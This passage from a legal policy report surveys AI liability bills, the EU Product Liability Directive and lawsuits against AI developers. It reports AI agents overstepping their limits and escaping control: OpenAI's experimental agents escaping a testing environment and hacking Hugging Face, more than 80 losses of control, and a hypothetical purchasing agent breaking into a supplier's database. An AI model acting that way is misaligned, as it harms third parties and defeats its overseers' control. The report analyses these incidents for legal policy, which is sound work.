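For a claim about design, the plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For instance, parents might argue that a chatbot should have ended conversations about suicide and referred their son to a crisis line, and point to a rival product that does this. The plaintiff wouldn't have to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out. The firm also traces part of the bill to a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that doesn't usually promote lawsuits.

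A system that violated an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. If a court treated SB 53 as such a law, a developer that skipped a promised test could face claims far above the $1 million penalty, provided the test addressed the risk that led to the injury. Compliance would count in the developer's favor but wouldn't rule out a defect.

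Supporters see the bill as ordinary consumer protection. Hawley said parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asked why AI should be "treated any differently". Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that strong product liability makes companies think about safety during design, not only after a failure. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports both statements and lists the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, among the endorsers. Its members would gain business from the bill, much as Goldberg and Hansen's firm presumably gains from defending companies.

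The bill defines harm broadly, to include financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A distortion of behavior is much harder for a jury to verify and value than a burned house, and insurers would have little experience with it. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that this raises questions of fairness and due process. Liability for past harm also does little for deterrence, because a company can't go back and take more care.

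A court would have to dismiss a business that merely used an AI system if the developer was a party to the case, was solvent and was subject to the court's jurisdiction, and the business hadn't substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the business could be liable in its place. An American start-up that built its product on a foreign company's open model could therefore end up paying for defects it didn't create and might not have been able to find. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States before offering a system there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a developer that doesn't appoint one may not deploy any AI system in the country, and the attorney general may seek an injunction.

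The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the United States had no federal AI law as of mid-October 2026 and that Congress was out of session until after the November elections.

#### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which includes similar liability rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, with the same exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. Blackburn hadn't formally introduced the bill when the firm wrote about it that month.

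The draft would also require developers of advanced AI to take part in federal evaluations or face fines of at least $1 million a day. If Congress later made release depend on passing an evaluation, opponents could challenge the official approval in court, and this part of the draft would create more risk of obstruction than all of its liability rules. An evaluation that only produces information would not give opponents an approval to challenge.

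Some in Washington wanted narrower liability. The Fulcrum summarizes recommendations that developers shouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability likely to produce excessive lawsuits. Ruling out responsibility for misuse would exclude many of the cases that most worry safety advocates, such as a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, covers misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

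#### Agents that harm strangers

AI agents, which use software and websites to carry out tasks on their own, can hurt people who never agreed to use them. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Keith's account of the panel, the incident arose from a training run.

A court might not let Hugging Face sue under the AI LEAD Act, because the bill's definition of a claimant includes companies but its list of who may sue names only attorneys general and individuals. The bill's rules on defective design also mostly apply to the system "at the time of sale or distribution", but Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI mainly blamed a model it used only internally and hadn't sold. The ARCH Act covers training, but it would apply to an intrusion only if the intrusion caused a catastrophe.

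Two proposals from October 2026 address this kind of harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the suits as claims for damages by people whom AI systems have harmed. An opponent who has not been harmed could not bring such a suit. Trahan was also one of the sponsors of the Great American AI Act, the federal draft that would override some state laws. That draft would preserve existing product liability claims, according to a summary from her office (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

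Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that federal and state attorneys general could sue to block companies that commit or attempt hacking offenses. Because an attempt would be enough, they could sue before an agent had damaged anything.

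### Fixed damages for a violation

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 combines suits for injuries with suits for breaches of rules on privacy and on how companies run their chatbots. Legislators introduced the bill on October 5, 2026, and a committee approved it two weeks later by a vote of 5–1–1. In mid-November it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*.

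New Jersey's A5607 would make a chatbot provider liable for "any injury to a user" from using the chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The state's current product liability law also imposes strict liability, but it requires proof of a defect. According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, the bill doesn't expressly keep or remove that requirement or the usual defenses.

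Suppose a chatbot gives a home cook a good recipe and the cook cuts a finger while following it. Under ordinary product liability law, the provider would owe nothing because the chatbot had no defect. Under a literal reading of the bill, the cook could argue that the injury came "from the use" of the chatbot. A judge would probably resist that reading, but a company can't count on it.

The clause comes from a model bill by the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) compare chatbots with a charger that starts a fire and airbags that fail to open. Both comparisons are good arguments for treating chatbots as products, but they involve defects, so they don't support liability for a product that worked properly.

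The bill would also let users sue providers for breaching a long list of duties. Providers couldn't sell chat logs, use them for advertising, or, in most cases, keep them for more than two years. They would also have to assess their chatbots' risks every month and reduce any they found. Users could seek their actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever was higher, plus legal fees.

Lawyers differ over whether an uninjured person could collect. National Law Review describes the plaintiffs as users "harmed by" violations, but the lawyer Scott Christie told the ABA Journal that plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove any harm, and that a single suit could cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The journalist Al Landes repeats his cost estimate in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. Illinois courts faced the same question in cases about fingerprints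 and held that a breach of the statute was enough.

Christie's figure looks low for a class action against a popular chatbot. Giella cites a Rutgers survey in which 57% of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT, or around 4 million adults. If a provider kept all their chats a month too long and each person could collect $5,000, the total would be $20 billion. It would be far more if each chat were a separate violation. Illinois's legislature limited fingerprint claims to one recovery per person only after White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. New Jersey could put that limit in the bill from the start.

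Small businesses could face these claims too, because a "provider" includes anyone who makes a chatbot available. A furniture shop with a customer service bot on its website would probably count as a provider, though it may have no control over how the developer stores the chats. A5607 has no exemption for bots used only for customer service, unlike California's law on companion chatbots.

EPIC reports that its lawyer Kara Williams told the committee the bill's liability framework was as important as its privacy rules. But the two can conflict. Users could download their chats at any time, which would help an injured person prove a case. However, the company would have to delete chats after two years, including any that could be evidence, unless another law required it to keep them. The model bill's limit was ten years, and the Future of Life Institute wants developers to keep safety records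 for six.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, has nearly the same rule on injuries as A5607 but leaves out the fixed damages. A user harmed by a chatbot could seek actual damages, legal fees and an injunction, according to the official synopsis in PolicyRisk's *CHATBOT PROVIDER-LIABILITY*. Omitting fixed damages avoids enormous claims over paperwork, but one injured user could still ask a judge to change or stop the product.

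### What is already law

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has let people sue over companion chatbots, which are designed for social or emotional relationships. Companies must have procedures for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. A person who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can seek an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

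The injury requirement rules out suits by people who only test chatbots for missing warnings, like the "tester" who sued more than 600 hotels. Most of the duties are also specific enough that a company can check whether it has complied. It can easily check whether a chatbot told a teenager that it was an AI, though the quality of a suicide protocol is more open to dispute.

California's AB 316, also passed in 2025, prevents companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but it creates no new right to sue. As the website Humanoid Liability explains, a company can still argue that its AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that the plaintiff shares the blame, or that it took ordinary care. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills contain a similar rule. This rule seems unlikely to block anything useful, since a company that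 took reasonable care keeps its best defense.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

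The directive is close to the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill but differs in two ways that bear on the objections. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model for free isn't liable. It also compensates people for death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not for financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. That limit makes claims easier to estimate, and presumably to insure, than those under the AI LEAD Act.

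According to the newsletter Material Tech, the EU dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers sue over damage caused by the fault or omission of AI developers, providers or users. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on carelessness. A business that loses money because of another company's AI will usually have to rely on those national laws, because the product directive compensates only individuals.

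### Whether a plaintiff could stop a release

| Bill or law | What the plaintiff must prove | Can an uninjured person sue? | Can a private plaintiff seek an injunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | The model caused a catastrophe | No | Not mentioned |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | A defect caused harm | No | Depends on existing state law |
| AI LEAD Act (U.S. bill) | Carelessness, a defect or a broken promise caused harm | No | Yes |
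| A5607, injuries (New Jersey bill) | Using the chatbot caused an injury | No | No, only the attorney general |
| A5607, privacy and operating rules | A violation | Disputed | No, only the attorney general |
| Chatbot Provider Liability Act (Illinois bill) | Using the chatbot caused an injury | No | Yes |
| SB 243 (California law) | A violation caused an injury | No | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect caused damage | No | No |

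None of these measures would require approval before release, so none would let a private opponent get an approval canceled. A plaintiff would nearly always have to wait until the product was in use and had hurt someone, whereas a neighbor who sues under CEQA can stop a building before anyone moves in.

Private injunctions most closely resemble lawsuits under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). Suppose a chatbot used by 50 million people gives one user in Illinois bad tax advice that costs him $2,000. Under the Illinois bill, he could seek the $2,000 and an order withdrawing the chatbot. He could also try to block a planned new version with the same fault. Merely requesting an order might give his lawyer more leverage in settlement talks than the damages claim.

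A plaintiff seeking an injunction would face serious obstacles. Judges usually weigh an injunction's cost to the defendant and the public, and could order the company only to fix the advice or add a warning. In federal court, where suits under the AI LEAD Act would be heard, a plaintiff must also show a real threat of future injury to himself, which would be hard for a user who has stopped using the chatbot. Legislatures could remove most of the remaining danger by limiting private plaintiffs to money, as A5607 does, or by limiting injunctions to the particular fault that caused the injury.

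A5607's duty to assess risks every month also resembles CEQA in that a user could argue that an assessment had overlooked a risk, and lawyers could repeat the argument with each new assessment. The attorney general would write rules on what companies must measure, and more exact rules would leave less to argue about. Goldberg and Hansen's objection to plaintiffs without injuries applies most strongly to this part of the bill and only weakly to the ARCH Act or the European directive.

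The requirement to wait for harm protects developers from obstruction, but it also prevents private suits from stopping a dangerous model in advance. Such suits can only deter developers through the threat of damages. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic circulated a draft federal law that would let the federal government block a model's release, The Straits Times reports. The government would need a judge's approval, and the model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion.

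## What the first lawsuits against AI developers show

Anthropic's draft would let the federal government ask a judge to block a dangerous model. Florida and a group of nonprofits have already asked judges to stop the development of new models, using general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Other states and injured people have also sued AI developers under laws that long predate AI.

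### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

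IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state also claims public nuisance, which in California means conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A judge would have to weigh the two, which is much the same open-ended judgment that the "unreasonable risk" standard in SB 1047 would have required.

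Neither claim is under SB 53, although it was in force at the time of the attack. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other statutes. But the older laws give Bonta more options. SB 53 penalizes false statements only about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its own framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading claims about any kind of safety. Under the older laws, a judge can also order changes. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

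The fines are harder to predict. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than half of one maximum penalty under SB 53. If it instead counted every customer whom the company had misled, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant. (As IBTimes UK points out, the 80 cases are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.)

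OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and Bonta opened a formal investigation about six weeks later. At the end of September he served the subpoena announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he sued seven weeks after that. This took less than four months in all, a small fraction of the time Texas took to bring its first biometric privacy suit.

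California's attorney general also sued a company that matters to the state's budget. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. The lawsuit is some evidence against the fear that an elected attorney general will be lenient with a major local employer, though it is easier to sue over an attack reported worldwide than over an unpublicized failure to run a test.

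Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, but the attack still happened. An attorney general can obtain such commitments only from a company that needs the office's approval, and most developers don't.

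California and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has told the state. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the company's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objects that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A statute like SB 53 would bind all of these labs, while a court order against OpenAI would influence the others only by example.

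Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who covers several cases against technology companies, agrees that trials can expose what such companies keep secret, but adds that this happens only if the case doesn't settle first. A settlement could improve OpenAI's safeguards and still leave other developers without the details they need to avoid the same mistakes.

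### Florida and eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Prosecutors had read conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court in September, about three months after Florida sued (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

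On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state judge for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the orders he wants. Some are narrow, such as a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The broadest would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. If the judge granted that order, it would in effect impose a licensing requirement on one company, without the deadlines or limits on challenges that a legislature could write into a licensing law.

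The order might not apply in California, where OpenAI develops its models. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the state law Uthmeier cites makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", and says it is doubtful that this one would apply outside Florida. By mid-November, more than six weeks after the motion was filed, the judge had not ruled on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

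OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, without a court order, when Florida filed the motion. Three days earlier, the company had announced that training remained paused after an agent escaped from a training environment. Pusateri said OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The order Florida sought would have taken that decision away from OpenAI until the case ended.

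Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped users plan violence. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports OpenAI's answer that no system is perfect and that it has added protections such as parental controls and reminders to take a break.

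Most of what these states want concerns the chatbot and its young users. But according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want to restrict the development of models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Researchers have no agreed test for alignment, so each side could bring experts who disagree about whether a model is aligned, and eight judges could reach different answers. If their orders applied to development anywhere, OpenAI would have to follow the strictest one throughout the country.

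A larger coalition has tried to stop OpenAI's testing without going to court. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a letter from several states demanding that the company stop all tests of the kind that led to the July attack until it shows that it can control them. The letter has no legal force, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws.

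These cases weaken one argument for letting only attorneys general enforce AI statutes. Goldberg and Hansen expect public officials to choose their cases more carefully than private plaintiffs do. But officials in nine states have asked courts to restrict the development of new models, in most cases under a standard that nobody knows how to apply. Limiting who can enforce an AI statute would not affect these suits, since the states brought them under other laws.

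### A private suit to freeze development

Four nonprofits made an even broader request when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

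This is close to what critics in the abundance movement fear. The plaintiffs don't claim that a chatbot or an agent injured them, and they want to stop the five companies from building more capable models, however carefully the companies test them. They also didn't need a private right of action in an AI safety statute, because they sued under the Unfair Competition Law, relying on state policies that favor safe AI development, forbid public nuisances and protect computers from unauthorized access.

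This law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they meet this requirement because the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to one of Aetna's policies. Money spent on the lawsuit itself would not have counted. If the same reasoning applies to AI, an advocacy group could meet the requirement by paying for a campaign against a developer before suing it, and the requirement would keep out far fewer uninjured plaintiffs than its wording suggests.

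The suit is still much weaker than a CEQA petition, because filing it doesn't automatically delay a release. The nonprofits need an order from a judge, who would weigh the harm they fear against the harm of halting a large part of an industry. Most judges would probably hesitate to issue such an order based on predictions, and an appeal would be certain. A narrower request, such as an order to keep agents in testing away from the public internet, would have a better chance and not stop any release.

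Both the nonprofits and Florida use the developers' own warnings as evidence. The nonprofits quote Elon Musk's remark that AI could destroy civilization and a filing by Anthropic to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Athrappully, Anthropic wrote in the filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. In its motion, Florida quotes OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of OpenAI's board.

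A company that publishes its failures gives its opponents more to quote, so lawyers may start advising executives to say less. Mandatory reports reduce this problem because a company can't choose to skip them. Legislatures could also protect voluntary reports from use in some lawsuits, but that would make it harder for injured people to prove what a developer knew.

### Suits by injured people

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her son, who had been talking to one of Character's chatbots. Moody's calls *Garcia v. Character Technologies* the first case to allege bodily injury from interaction with an AI chatbot. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, and in 2025 the judge rejected their arguments on three points that matter for later cases.

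Character argued that its chatbot was a service, so product liability law did not apply. The judge allowed the claims because they concerned design features, such as the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and not the ideas in the messages. The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages as speech, but the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. Google objected that it had not provided the chatbot. The judge found that Google could be liable as a component maker, because the plaintiff alleged that Google had built the underlying language model and that this model made the app defective.

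The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and it helps families whose complaint is about missing safeguards more than it would help the victims of a biological attack. If criminals used a model to design a weapon, the harm would come from the information in its answers, and a developer could argue that the claim was about ideas rather than missing safeguards.

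Many social media companies have escaped similar suits through Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A New York appeals court relied on it to reject claims that recommendation algorithms had contributed to a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Moody's notes that AI companies have generally not tried this defense, probably because their own systems generate much of the content.

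The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 for negligence and wrongful death. The case was still proceeding in California state court that December, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* (2025). Seven more suits followed in California in early November. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that those plaintiffs want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and to alert the emergency contacts of users who express suicidal thoughts. These changes would address a particular fault, and OpenAI could make them without withdrawing the product.

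In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a woman alleges that xAI's chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Stone (2026) notes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that she sued only the developer, not the users who wrote the requests. Her claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. The case should help show how far a developer is responsible when customers deliberately misuse its model, which is also the central question if terrorists or hackers use one.

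Survivors of the Florida State University shooting and relatives of those killed have also sued OpenAI. In November 2026, nineteen months after the shooting, the company was still arguing that the law doesn't recognize their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). One widow has told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, so the speech question from *Garcia* is open again before a different judge.

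| Case | Filed | What the suit is about | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | A user's suicide | Settled after the judge refused to dismiss it |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | A user's suicide | Pending in December 2025 |
| *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* | Early 2026 | Sexual images of a woman who did not consent | Pending in February 2026 |
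| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Harm to users, later also loss of control over agents | Request for an injunction pending in November 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Harm to users, especially minors | Allegations only |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | November 2026 | Risk of catastrophe | Allegations only |
| California v. OpenAI | November 2026 | Agents that attacked other organizations | Allegations only |

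No court is known to have delayed a model's release because of these cases. Discovery has also revealed little so far. California learned of the 80 incidents from OpenAI, and Florida's prosecutors read the accused gunman's conversations before the state sued.

### Whether the suits have made developers more careful

OpenAI changed ChatGPT soon after the Raine family sued, without a court order. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that within about a month of the suit, Bonta told Bloomberg he was "encouraged" by his talks with Altman and thought the company was working urgently on changes. But the suit, the publicity and Bonta's questions all came within weeks of each other, and California's legislature was about to regulate companion chatbots. OpenAI might have made the same changes if a newspaper had reported the death and the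 family had never sued.

xAI's response to the images is just as hard to explain, because the company faced both a private suit and an investigation that Bonta opened in January 2026. The company says it blocks users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Bonta's office is also adding in-house expertise on AI, which may matter more in the long run.

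When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company already faced the Raine case, at least seven similar suits and one brought by Florida. Those suits concerned conversations with users and gave OpenAI little reason to secure its testing, so the attack is weak evidence against liability in general. A better test would be whether developers secure their testing more carefully after the first large judgment over an escaped agent, but no court has issued such a judgment.

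Incident counts won't show whether lawsuits make developers safer as long as developers do most of the counting. Suppose OpenAI has 80 incidents one year and reports all of them, and the state sues. The next year, OpenAI reports 20. It may have improved its safeguards, or its lawyers may have decided that fewer events qualify as a loss of control. Only an outside auditor with access to the logs could tell which happened. Counts of incidents and lawsuits also leave out any case in which a company abandons a dangerous model for fear of being sued.

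### The Trump administration's case for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would make AI safer than new rules would. President Trump has said the Justice Department should also step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the consequences for not complying as unspecified. Because developers can't weigh an unspecified penalty, the warning probably deters them less than even SB 53's small fines.

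Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on cybersecurity and product liability may not be strong enough for the federal government to hold developers responsible for what their agents do. Criminal hacking laws generally require someone to have intended the break-in, and OpenAI says no human directed its agents' actions. Product liability also fits poorly when a company is testing a model it hasn't sold. Negligence fits better, but few precedents address how careful a developer has to be when testing an agent.

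Hugging Face would be an obvious plaintiff to test the administration's view, since it knows who attacked it and can measure what the repairs cost. News reports on California's case mention no suit by the company. It may have decided that its losses were too small to justify the expense, or that it would rather cooperate with OpenAI than fight it. If so, its decision illustrates Shavell's point that victims can sue too little. A public suit like California's can make up for the missing private one.

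The federal government has other options, including the Federal Trade Commission's open investigation of the whole industry, though Myrow warns that such inquiries can take years. For now, states are doing most of the enforcement of existing law that the administration wants, even though Trump has tried to block their AI safety legislation. Their suits rest on general laws, which the Great American AI Act would leave in place.

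Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. This matters little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own agents. But if a retailer's AI purchasing agent broke into a supplier's database to find a lower price, a court would have to decide how much of the blame lay with the retailer's instructions and how much with the developer's training.

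## Designs between attorney-general-only enforcement and open private suits

The nonprofits that asked a San Francisco judge to freeze AI development didn't have to notify any official before they sued, but several older American laws would have required it. These laws let private people start a case or collect money, but they give the government a chance to act first, or they limit what a winner can get. Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act, whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act and compulsory nuclear insurance under the Price-Anderson Act are all decades old. AI bills have more often included a newer device, the safe harbor, which protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions.

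### Notice and government priority under the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 forbids a factory to discharge more pollution into a river than its permit allows. People whose interests may be harmed by a violation can sue the polluter in federal court, but they must first notify the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency and wait 60 days. They can't sue if the state or federal government is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation in court. A winning plaintiff can get an injunction and legal fees, while any penalties go to the U.S. Treasury.

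The waiting period gives the company time to fix the problem and the government time to take over. Courts enforce it strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), dairy farmers sued a county over pollution from its landfill, under a waste law with a similar notice rule. They won at trial, but the Supreme Court threw the case out seven years after it began because they had notified only the county, not the state or the federal agency. Two years earlier, in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation*, the Court held that citizens can't use the Clean Water Act to sue over violations that are wholly in the past.

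A company can try to abuse the government's priority by arranging for the government to sue it first. In April 1992 Friends of the Earth notified Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina, that it would sue over mercury in the company's wastewater. Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state to sue first, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day of the waiting period, the state settled for $100,000. The trial judge ruled that this wasn't diligent prosecution and let the private suit continue. He found that Laidlaw had broken its mercury limit 489 times and ordered it to pay $405,800, although it had saved about $1.1 million by not complying. Giving the government priority therefore works only if a judge can check that its case is genuine.

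The plaintiffs in Laidlaw could easily prove the violations because permit holders must measure their own discharges and file public reports. A plaintiff can compare the reported discharge with the permit limit, which leaves little room for the arguments about missing topics that are common in CEQA cases. SB 53 gives outsiders much less evidence, so a citizen suit over a promised test would be practical only if the law also made developers publish which tests they ran.

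### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to catch contractors who cheated the Union army. A typical plaintiff today might be a nurse who discovers that her hospital bills Medicare for scans it never performed. She files a complaint under seal, which keeps it secret even from the hospital, and gives her evidence to the Justice Department. The department has 60 days to investigate, though judges often extend this for years. It can then take over the case, leave it to her, or ask the judge to dismiss it. The hospital can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The nurse usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

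Whistleblowers filed 979 suits under the False Claims Act in the 2024 fiscal year. Their cases brought in about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion that the government recovered under the act, according to the Justice Department. These sums show that insiders bring the government cases it might not have found, but they don't measure how much fraud the act prevents.

Congress has struggled to decide how strictly to screen these suits. In 1943, after people began copying criminal indictments to claim a share of the money, it barred suits based on information the government already had. The bar also excluded people who had supplied that information themselves, and few suits followed. In 1986 Congress again allowed suits by plaintiffs who were the original source of the information. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government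 can intervene to dismiss a suit it had earlier left to the whistleblower, and that judges should nearly always agree if it gives reasonable grounds.

A suit of this kind can't stop a product from reaching the market, because the plaintiff seeks only money. In AI, it would be useful to an employee who knows that her company skipped a test. SB 53 protects her from retaliation but gives her no share of the penalty. Even 30% of the $1 million maximum would be only $300,000. She might have to pay a lawyer out of that, and other AI companies might never hire her again. A legislature that wanted such suits would have to raise the penalty.

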